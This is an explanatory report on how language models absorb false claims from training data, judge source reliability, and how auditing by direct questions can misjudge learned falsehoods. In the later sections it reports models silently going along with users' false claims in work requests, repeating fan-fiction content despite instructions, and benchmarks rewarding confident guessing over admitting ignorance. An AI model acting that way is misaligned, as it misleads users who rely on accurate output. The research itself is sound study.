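If 70% of the texts in a corpus are wrong about something and all repeat the same false answer, the model will probably give that answer the highest probability. If the wrong texts are split evenly among ten false answers, each appears in only 7% of the corpus, and the true answer is the most common at 30%. A chatbot that gives its most probable answer would then be right, even if its probabilities only matched how often each answer appears in the corpus.

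The effect that makes the usual test misleading can still help a model answer correctly. Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions, choosing the most probable token at each step. The 86-million-weight model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for the one trained with coherent errors.

Popular medical myths are closer to the coherent case, because the pages in Dolma that link vaccines to autism support the same false claim, though they may disagree about details.

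### Is it about compression?

Krestnikov originally explained these results as an effect of compression. A model that predicts text well can help store it in less space, because predictable text takes fewer bits to record. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A false rule can be as compact as the true one, which would explain why models learn coherent errors so well. If this is right, the preference for correct answers should grow as the false rule becomes more complicated.

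Two experiments seemed to support this, but Krestnikov now treats both as negative controls. They show that the usual measures can rise a lot while the preference for correct answers stays flat or falls.

The first experiment used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. The correct solution was more probable than the wrong one in 47% of comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. An earlier version of the paper made this result its central argument. But the extra rules had only divided the probability of the wrong answers among more forms. The correct solution's share of the total probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

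The second experiment used a single false rule, which added a number from a table to the product of *a* and *b*, and varied the table's length. The remainder when *a* is divided by that length determined which entry to add. With one entry, the rule always added the same number, while with 64 entries the model had 64 numbers to learn. As the table grew, the correct solution's share in the largest model rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong solution in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% when the comparison included every wrong solution the table could produce. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many entries, which leaves less for the one that appeared in training.

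The one-entry table is also an exception to the main result. It is a coherent error, but the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size, reaching 62.6% in the smallest model. This may be because the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So we can't conclude that models learn every consistent falsehood as readily as the truth.

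A later experiment suggests that predictability matters instead. Each problem kept the same set of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, and only the method of choosing among them changed. The correct answer's share was about 55% to 57% when the choice was random, but 43% to 45% when the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem. In a third version, the choice followed a fixed rule involving all the numbers, which the models never learned. The share was then 53% to 56%, close to the result for random errors. A false pattern therefore seems to compete with the truth only if the model can learn it.

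When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer the corpus used, the correct one still had about 64% to 72% of the probability. The 43% figure therefore does not show that models came to prefer the false pattern. They may just have become less sure of the arithmetic.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Mathematics is also unusual because a program can list every possible error, which can rarely be done for a question about medicine or history. The false rules in these experiments conflicted only with correct solutions, whereas a medical myth on the web may also conflict with statistics, biology textbooks and reports of clinical trials. The experiments do not test whether a large model can use such conflicts to favour the truth.

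### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested larger models trained on ordinary text. They used OLMo 3 and Apertus, two recent families of open models with up to 32 and 70 billion weights, respectively. The developers released copies of each model saved at many points during pretraining, so the researchers could follow how it changed.

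Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims and their correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. The model then judged a less obvious claim, which was either a surprising truth, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or a common misconception. A model that had learned to recognise what sounds true would do well on the obvious claims and badly on the less obvious ones.

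The models' accuracy rose and fell during pretraining, sometimes changing suddenly from one saved copy to the next. Wen and colleagues graph these results but give no percentages for them in the text. The paper's most dramatic figures, a fall from 81% to 0% and a recovery to 81.7%, come from an arithmetic test where the answers to the example questions ran 1, 2, 3 and so on. This pattern could lead the model to continue the sequence instead of doing the sum.

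Scores on ordinary tests of general knowledge and text classification stayed stable over the same period, so general instability doesn't seem to be the cause. Wen and colleagues think that shallow patterns and more general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text it has recently trained on may decide which wins. They have some evidence for this from the arithmetic test, where they could push a model towards copying the sequence or towards doing the sum by choosing which pretraining text to continue with. They did not try this with the truth test.

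A model that fails this test may still have learned the fact. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, models' internal activity still differed between true and false statements when a prompt to lie made them answer wrongly. The saved copies had also only been pretrained, so the results do not show how a finished chatbot would judge the same claims.

### Errors that clean data would not remove

Deleting every false statement from a corpus should remove most imitative falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues expect any well-calibrated model to make other mistakes even then. Their result about birthdays that appear only once is a special case of a more general argument that connects writing true statements to recognising them.

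Suppose half of the statements in a quiz are true ones from the training text and the other half are plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without further training by accepting each statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements, and rejecting the rest.

The model can make two kinds of mistake in the quiz, and both lead it to write false statements. If it accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes write it.

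Rejecting true statements has a less direct effect. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The true ones can take up only a little of it, because each has a low probability and there are few of them compared with the false ones. Most of the rest therefore goes to false statements. Adding the two effects together gives

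$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_quiz is its error rate on the quiz, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the formula's version for questions is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the birthday statements in the quiz, it will give a wrong date at least about 19.5% of the time. False text in the corpus would probably raise the error rate further.

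Other errors come from a model's design. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It always answered 2 or 3, probably because it processes tokens, which often contain several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Removing false statements from the corpus would not have helped DeepSeek-V3 count the letters.

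A program could avoid all mistakes by answering a fixed list of questions from an accurate database, doing sums with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining rewards.

Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

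One proposal is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to deduct points for mistakes. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure should decline to answer, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

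A model could get a perfect score on TruthfulQA's main measure, truthfulness, by answering "No comment" to every question, so Lin and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were.

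## Can a model learn which texts and sources to trust?

A model that relies on how often an answer appears will learn popular errors. In Dolma, 61% of the documents that take a side say that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer. If the other 39% were also right about vaccines, antibiotics and most other things the model has learned, while many of the 61% were not, a careful reader would give the minority more weight. A model could in principle do the same, using a document's other statements, or a label such as its web address, as clues to whether it is reliable.

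### Do true statements appear together?

The other statements in a text are a useful clue only if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. In the paper's example, a text claiming that the moon landing was a hoax may also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability. Tracking a text's reliability would therefore lower the model's loss, even if nobody has labelled the text as reliable or unreliable.

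In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024), Joshi and colleagues had made a similar proposal, that models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, or "personas", some truthful and some not. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this account as assuming that truthful and untruthful writers use different words. An encyclopedia is formal and a social media post is usually casual, so a model could use style to infer which kind of writer to imitate.

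Style is a weak clue, though, since anyone can write a false claim in the style of an encyclopedia. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could learn to tell true statements from false ones in an artificial world where the two don't differ in style.

### A world with two statements per text

Every text in this world has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. For example, a text could be "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British", with each phrase counted as one token. A hidden variable determines whether the text is reliable. With probability ρ, it is reliable and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the text picks both at random from a list of |*A*| attributes.

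Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes but ignores the first statement when it predicts the last token. Its best strategy is to give the correct attribute the probability

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

and each wrong attribute the probability (1 − ρ)/|*A*|.

A model that checks the first statement can predict the last token better. If the text gives "Paris" as France's capital, it is almost certainly reliable, so the model can give "British" a probability close to 1. If the text gives "Rome", the last token will be random, and the model should give every attribute the same probability, 1/|*A*|.

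We can measure the benefit in bits. A model saves one bit on a token when it doubles the probability it gives to that token. If the list of attributes is long, checking the first statement saves an average of

$$H_2(\rho) = \rho \log_2 \frac{1}{\rho} + (1-\rho) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The first term comes from reliable texts, where checking raises the probability of the correct attribute from ρ to 1. The second term comes from random texts, where checking raises the probability of whichever attribute appears from (1 − ρ)/|*A*| to 1/|*A*|.

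When ρ = 0.5, checking doubles the probability for both reliable and random texts, so the average saving is 1 bit, the largest possible. When ρ = 0.99, checking saves only 0.0145 bits on each reliable text but 6.64 bits on each random one. Since only 1% of texts are random, the average saving is about 0.08 bits.

Telling true from false therefore helps a model less as false text becomes rarer, and doesn't help at all if there is none. In the experiments, models took longer to learn the distinction when ρ was higher. They still learned it at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, so in this artificial world, at least, a little false text helps a model learn to recognise falsehood. A simpler model, in which the researchers fixed some of the weights, learned the distinction even at ρ = 1.

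The formula also assumes that the two statements are either both reliable or both random. Real writers mix accurate and inaccurate statements, so one statement's accuracy is weaker evidence about the next. But most real texts contain many more than two statements to compare.

### Memorising first, then separating true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small model on these texts, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. It learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability of nearly 1, even in texts that began with a false statement. It did not start to lower this probability when the first statement was false until after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts.

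At about the same time, the model's internal activity began to separate true from false texts. At each position in a text, a model represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers could tell whether a text was reliable by multiplying each number by a fixed weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. Researchers call this a linear separation because it uses only a weighted sum.

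The separation comes from comparing the text with the model's memory. When the text gives "Paris" as France's capital, the numbers for the subject and the attribute largely cancel out. When it gives "Rome", they don't, so the total is larger. The model then rescales everything to a standard size, a step called normalisation. A larger total has to be shrunk more, which also weakens the model's prediction for the next attribute, so the model is less certain after a false statement than after a true one.

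The researchers saw the same two phases when they trained somewhat larger models on pairs of English sentences. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

Models that learned from ordinary text also show signs of this behaviour. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, had to complete a sentence about the language somebody speaks. It gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers then changed the model's internal numbers by adding the average difference between its numbers for true sentences and for false ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the model's signal has some effect on what it writes.

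In Pythia 6.9B, an open model from 2023, the two phases overlapped. After 3,000 training steps, the model completed 24% of a set of facts correctly, and a linear classifier scored 0.59 at telling true contexts from false ones (guessing would score 0.5). By the last step, the figures were 87.5% and 0.83. The separation between true and false contexts built up gradually over many layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation. Normalisation did not create it, so Pythia seems to produce its signal in a different way.

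### The common answer looks true

The "truth" that these models learn is agreement with what appeared most often in their training data. In the artificial world, the correct attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. Wrong attributes are random, so even when half of the texts are random, each wrong attribute appears with a given subject only about 0.1% of the time, and a model can hardly memorise it.

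A popular myth is more like a coherent error. A model that had memorised the myth would treat a text contradicting it as false, and might then become less confident about the rest of that text. A linear signal of this kind could make the problem worse.

It could also help, as in the fluoride example. A medical encyclopedia might contradict one popular myth but match what the model has memorized on a hundred other points. A model that weighed all these points could infer that the encyclopedia is reliable and favor its answer over the myth. The experiments don't test this, because each text contains only two statements and both come from the same kind of text. The most important open question about the hypothesis is whether large models judge reliability this way during pretraining.

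### The evidence from real articles

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false statements cluster in ordinary text. They used a set of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled each event, and kept only the events labelled certainly true or certainly false. About 2.09% of these were labelled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have this label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. The researchers concluded that false assertions tend to appear in the same articles.

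However, the labels record what the text says happened, not whether the text is accurate. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection the articles come from, and uses "certain-false" for an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen. If a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time", the stopping is labelled certain-false, even though the sentence may be accurate. Annotators had to judge from the text alone, so if an article had invented a battle, they would have labelled the battle as certainly true.

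The result therefore shows that events which did not happen tend to appear in the same articles. This is unsurprising, because an article about a failed rescue or a cancelled concert will probably mention several. One annotation rule may have added to the effect, since it extends an event's label to related events in the same article. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) first collected them from Wikipedia for *MAVEN*, and Wikipedia is an unlikely place to find clusters of false claims.

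This leaves the hypothesis without direct evidence from real text. It is still plausible, since the documents in Dolma that support medical myths came mostly from certain kinds of site, such as commercial health sites and personal blogs. A proper test would check many claims in each document against outside evidence to see whether the false ones cluster. The results from the artificial world don't depend on the article count, but they show only what a model can learn if the hypothesis holds.

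### Learning to trust a label

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether models can learn from a label that shows where a statement comes from. It examined whether Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, would absorb statements from a reliable source more fully than statements from an unreliable one. A model that had absorbed "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would suggest travelling to Rome when asked how to get to the tower.

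The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned the model in two stages. The first stage included definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might say that "abc" was Socrates when all the answers about "abc" described someone else.

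In the second stage, the model saw new aliases and definitions with the same two tags, but no questions or answers. The tag was now the only clue to which definitions to believe. In tests, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences in learning "small but significant". The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

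In the first stage, the model partly absorbed definitions from the unreliable source, even though they were always wrong. Its answers were slightly worse with these false definitions than with no definition at all, although the correct answers were in its training data.

The effect grew when the tags were more consistent. When they were nearly always right about reliability, the model absorbed the few false definitions tagged reliable more than the true ones tagged unreliable. Trust in a source can therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

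The researchers could not explain one result. They gave the model some new definitions marked with a third tag that it had never seen. In one test, which asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. It may have learned to distrust the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one.

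The effect was larger in bigger models and became noticeable at about a billion weights. It also depended on word order. In the direct test, the model showed no preference for the reliable tag when the person's name came before the alias. Models of this kind often learn "A is B" without learning "B is A".

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used more natural labels with GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the two news sources. The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20 chatbots.

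The model gave the TechNews description 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40, 100% of the time when it had been right about 90% of them, and 92% of the time when it had been right about 75%. When both sources were equally reliable, the model gave the TechNews description 60% of the time. It learned to give the more reliable source's description nearly every time, rather than matching how often that source had been right.

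This result is more impressive than the small effect from random tags, but the task was easier because the model only had to recall a description. Early experiments in which it had to use the description to behave like the chatbot were inconclusive. Both studies used old models and small training sets. They also used labels on every statement, which made reliability much easier to learn than it would be from a web crawl.

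### Web addresses in training data

Ordinary pretraining usually gives a model less help. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models learn from text without information about where it came from, so they have to recognise sources mostly by style. A model also rarely sees several documents on the same subject together, so to notice that two disagree, it has to compare the one it is reading with what it has already learned.

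One possible remedy is to restore web addresses to the training documents. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models on documents together with information such as their web addresses. An address could work like the tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment. Even if nobody tells the model which sites are more accurate, it may learn which sites' pages help to predict other text.

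Ahdritz and Kleiman consider this a promising way to teach models about sources, but note that the models trained this way so far are small and lack the later training that a finished chatbot gets. A web address also doesn't always identify the original source. For example, scripted Chinese news has been copied onto other sites. And if a model judges a site by how well the site's content predicts the rest of the corpus, a site that repeats popular myths could seem reliable.

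### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

A trained chatbot also uses sources when it searches the web. If it repeats a false claim from an unreliable site, it may have misjudged the site, or it may have correctly judged the site unreliable but repeated the claim anyway. Better information about websites would help only with the first problem.

The SMeL Test shows that the second problem is common. Ahdritz and Kleiman used GPT-4o to write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that models could not already know the answers. The documents imitated sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document had a web address and appeared among irrelevant pages, as it might in search results. The researchers instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

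There were three tasks. In one, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the model should have said "I don't know". In another, a good and a bad source gave slightly different answers to a question. In the last, the model had to summarise a good and a bad source without using anything from the bad one. Here are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good source, where there was one, was *Britannica*:

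| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give *Britannica*'s answer | Used fan fiction in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, could clearly tell *Britannica* from fan fiction, and chose *Britannica* almost every time. All the models could also say which sources were better when the researchers asked them directly. Yet o3 took the answer from fan fiction almost every time it had no better source, and included fan fiction in nearly half of its summaries.

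Some of Gemini's written reasoning shows how this happens. While preparing one summary, it wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution, but it then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. In another case, two news articles gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know".

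That last answer counted as an error, although some people would call it sensible caution. The first task is also rather artificial, because a person might reasonably repeat the only answer available and say where it came from. But the models were explicitly told not to answer without a reliable source, and including fan fiction in a factual summary is hard to defend.

The gap between good and bad sources was unusually obvious in these invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted contradictory details into pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and tested models on them. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 29% of the time and Gemini 24%, compared with averages of 20% and 9% on the invented documents. The real articles were more alike in style, which may have made the difference in quality easier to miss.

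### Do models believe reliable news sites more?

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a source changes a model's answer. Its test, Learn2Discern, uses questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answers, the researchers tell it that a named news site gave a certain answer, then ask for its answer again.

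The researchers multiplied the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 and attributed the result to one of 132 real news sites. The sites varied separately in popularity and reliability, according to a score that combines several existing ratings. A model with good judgement should change its answer more when the site is reliable.

The 13 models hardly changed their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. The rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. This measure is rough because it combines questions with answers of very different sizes. A fairer measure compares pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier. The models changed their answer more for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of those pairs, where chance would give 50%. A site's popularity had a slightly stronger effect than its reliability, with an overall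 correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03.

One explanation is that the models treated the site's answer as hearsay, since they had only the user's word for it. To test this, the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the quotation, or presented the quotation as a search result, but the results were similar.

The researchers also checked whether the models misjudged sites or failed to use their own judgements. They asked the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so the models could partly tell which sites were reliable but made many mistakes. How much the models then changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the real scores. The models would therefore not have followed even perfect ratings consistently.

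We shouldn't expect a correlation of 1, though. A model that is confident in its answer should ignore a wildly wrong number from any newspaper. How much its answer changes should also depend on the claim and on whether the newspaper is likely to be well informed about the subject.

Learn2Discern measures the effect of the claim separately, by calculating how much closer to the truth it would bring the model:

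$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

Here *P*₁ is the model's first answer, *T* is the true answer and *C* is the site's claim. If *T* is 30%, *P*₁ is 40% and *C* is 60%, then *I* is 10 − 30 = −20, so the model should not move towards the claim. If *C* is 30% instead, *I* is 10 − 0 = 10, so the model should move towards it.

Models varied more on this measure. The correlation between *I* and the size of the change was 0.22 for OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the 13, and −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst. When its first answer was correct and the site's was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When any of the models changed a wrong first answer, the new answer was further from the truth 51% of the time. That figure would probably be lower in a real search, because four of the five multipliers produce a false claim.

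Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can use general reasoning to spot an implausible number, but needs specific knowledge to judge a news site. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so we don't know whether the latest ones have the same weakness.

Models also used outside claims best on the question sets where their own first answers were most accurate. A model that knows little about a subject is less able to tell whether a search result is wrong, which is a problem for using web search to fill gaps in what it knows.

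Asking a model to rate the source first helped somewhat. Telling it to weigh its first answer against the new evidence also made it more sensitive to reliability, but more likely to abandon correct answers.

### A record of being right

In the Learn2Discern experiments, models had to remember what they had learned about each news site. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) instead gave models the evidence in the prompt. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, read about two villagers, Oren and Teo, who forecast a river's level every week. A log showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10.

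All six models used the log, choosing to consult the better forecaster in at least 96% of trials. When he made a new forecast, they rated it 16 to 41 points more likely to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the same forecast from the other man. Models can evidently weigh sources by reliability when given the record. This suggests that much of their difficulty with news sites is in recalling and applying what they have learned, though the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

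Guan then tested whether this trust extended to the villagers' explanations for events such as a summer fever. One explanation was natural (for example, the fever came from goat pens) and the other was spiritual (it came from the spirits of a burial ground). For five of the six models, support from the better forecaster added 18 to 30 points more to a natural explanation than support from the worse forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most six points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly used the forecasters' records for either kind of explanation.

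This isn't necessarily a failure. Predicting river levels is some evidence that a person understands the local area, but very little that he knows about ghosts. The models also rated spiritual explanations very unlikely to begin with, so an endorsement may not have been enough to change their answers. To test this, Guan told the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. Four of the models still gave the track record much less weight for spiritual explanations, but Qwen3.5-27B now gave it about the same weight for both kinds of explanation.

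The forecaster's account of his success also affected the models. In some prompts he said he read a marked post in the water, and in others that a river spirit told him the answer. His record was the same in both, but the advantage it gave his natural explanations was 5 to 18 points smaller when he credited the spirit. For GPT-5 the advantage disappeared. A strange account of one's own methods can be a reason for doubt, but the log already showed how well his method worked for forecasting the river.

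In another experiment, Guan compared how credible people and models found meaningless statements written in a New Age style. People rated the statements 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they came from a scientist than when they came from a spiritual leader. Most models found them more credible from the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements with equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most models switched to the scientist. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it's unclear how general the pattern is. But the results suggest that a model may judge a source partly by whether the speaker seems to fit the subject, which is a poor guide to whether the statement is true.

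## Does questioning a model reveal the false claims it has learned?

The usual way to check whether a model has learned a false claim is to ask the model about it. An auditor might ask "What is the capital of France?" and mark the answer right or wrong. If the model is open, the auditor can also compare the probabilities it gives to "Paris" and to a particular wrong answer.

Questioning a model is enough only if its answers predict what it will do with a claim elsewhere. People also ask chatbots for briefings, computer code and advice, and a false claim can spoil any of these without appearing in the text. In recent experiments, direct questions overstated the effect of false training text in some cases and missed it in others.

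### A guessing game with false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight open models on statements about capital cities. The models had between 0.5 and 48 billion weights, and most were small by current standards. For some countries, the researchers added 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then compared the probabilities the models gave to the true and false capitals as endings to sentences about each country. The false capital was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of these direct tests.

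The researchers also used the models in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program never shows the model the whole board, and the model's training text contained nothing about the game. The program always follows the same rule, so its choice on a given board depends only on the model's answers.

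In the game, any two cities are on opposite sides of four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change which city is chosen. The false capital can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favor it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break.

For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of each model on the same text with true capitals in place of the false ones. These are some of the results:

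| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in game, after true / false training | True capital chosen in game, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |
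| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

Across all eight models, training on false claims increased how often the model chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Someone who saw only the direct tests would expect a much larger effect.

But counting how often a model chooses the false capital also understates the damage. After training on false statements, Gemma chose the true capital 26.4 points less often and the false capital 10.3 points more often. In most of the extra mistakes, it chose another city on the board. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match can be a third city, so an error that looks unrelated may still come from the false statements.

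The truthfully trained copies matter because further training on any text can change a model. In a related test, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to write "A" or "B" to show which group contained a capital. After training on true statements, it answered every direct question correctly but responded to all 768 of these prompts by repeating a passage from its training text. Without this copy for comparison, the researchers could have blamed similar failures in the copy trained on false statements on the false content.

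### Correct answers, wrong decisions

A direct test can also miss the effect of false training on a fact. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the game, the 0.5-billion-weight model switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, 26 of which involved facts that had passed the direct test. The 1.5-billion-weight model switched on 18 boards, 12 of which involved such facts. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only about three boards at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

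These facts passed after both kinds of training, but they came much closer to failing after false training. In the smaller model, truthful training made the true capital about 100 million times as probable as the false one, averaged per token. After false training, it was only about 1.2 times as probable.

Whether a model reveals a false claim can also depend on how it is told to answer. Tian and Rizoiu tested a model trained on the false claim that Chile's capital is Berlin. Asked for the capital's currency alone, it answered "Chilean peso". When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions to three models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they gave only the answer. Naming the capital first makes the model use the false fact, which it can otherwise bypass by recalling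 the currency directly.

Much larger chatbots have a similar gap between what they can answer and what they do. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside ordinary work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when given them alone, but went along with 90% of those same claims in a work request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went along with 31%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight, with 19%.

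These rates call for some caution because the requests discouraged unsolicited comments and the researchers tried up to ten versions of each one. In some cases, then, the model didn't mention the mistake because it was following instructions. But a user who includes a mistake in a request probably doesn't want a polished document that repeats it, and asking the model directly about the claim wouldn't have predicted that it would write one.

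Smaller changes in wording can also have a large effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) put falsehoods about 25 facts to Minerva-7B, a small model, in five ways, keeping the final question and the invitation to correct the falsehood the same. The model answered wrongly for three facts when the prompt stated a false premise, but for 18 when it presupposed the falsehood.

### The bushfire story

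Misinformation on the web usually comes as a story rather than a single error like a false capital, so Tian and Rizoiu also trained a small Qwen model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. (They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text and Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to a January 2020 police update, 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

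The researchers trained other copies on corrected posts or on neutral text, with three training runs for each version. They then gave every model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that police had made arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. The count varied between the three runs on false posts (five, two and eight out of 12), so the exact rate is uncertain. The claim appeared most often in response to requests for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers.

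Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people. An auditor who searched for "183" would miss more than half of the false answers and could also flag accurate ones, because 183 people did face legal action.

The researchers tested which part of the posts taught models the story by writing passages that combined either number, 24 or 183, with either "charges" or "arrests for arson". Passages about arrests led models to repeat the arrest claim in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages about charges never led models to make that claim, even with the wrong number. The models had learned the number and the accusation separately, so correcting one wouldn't necessarily remove the other.

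Later in training, the models also repeated the false number less often, but their answers were still usually too high. Tian and Rizoiu repeatedly asked them how many people police had charged, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Partway through training on the false posts, 22 of 48 replies were "183", but by the end only three were. Most of the others had become 133, which is also above both thresholds. The number of wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

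Not all of these mistakes came from the posts. Models trained on neutral text also often answered 133, and they gave the wrong result in 68 of 96 cases. Models trained on corrected posts gave the wrong result in 48 of 96 cases, and no model answered 24 at the end of training.

### What later correction repaired

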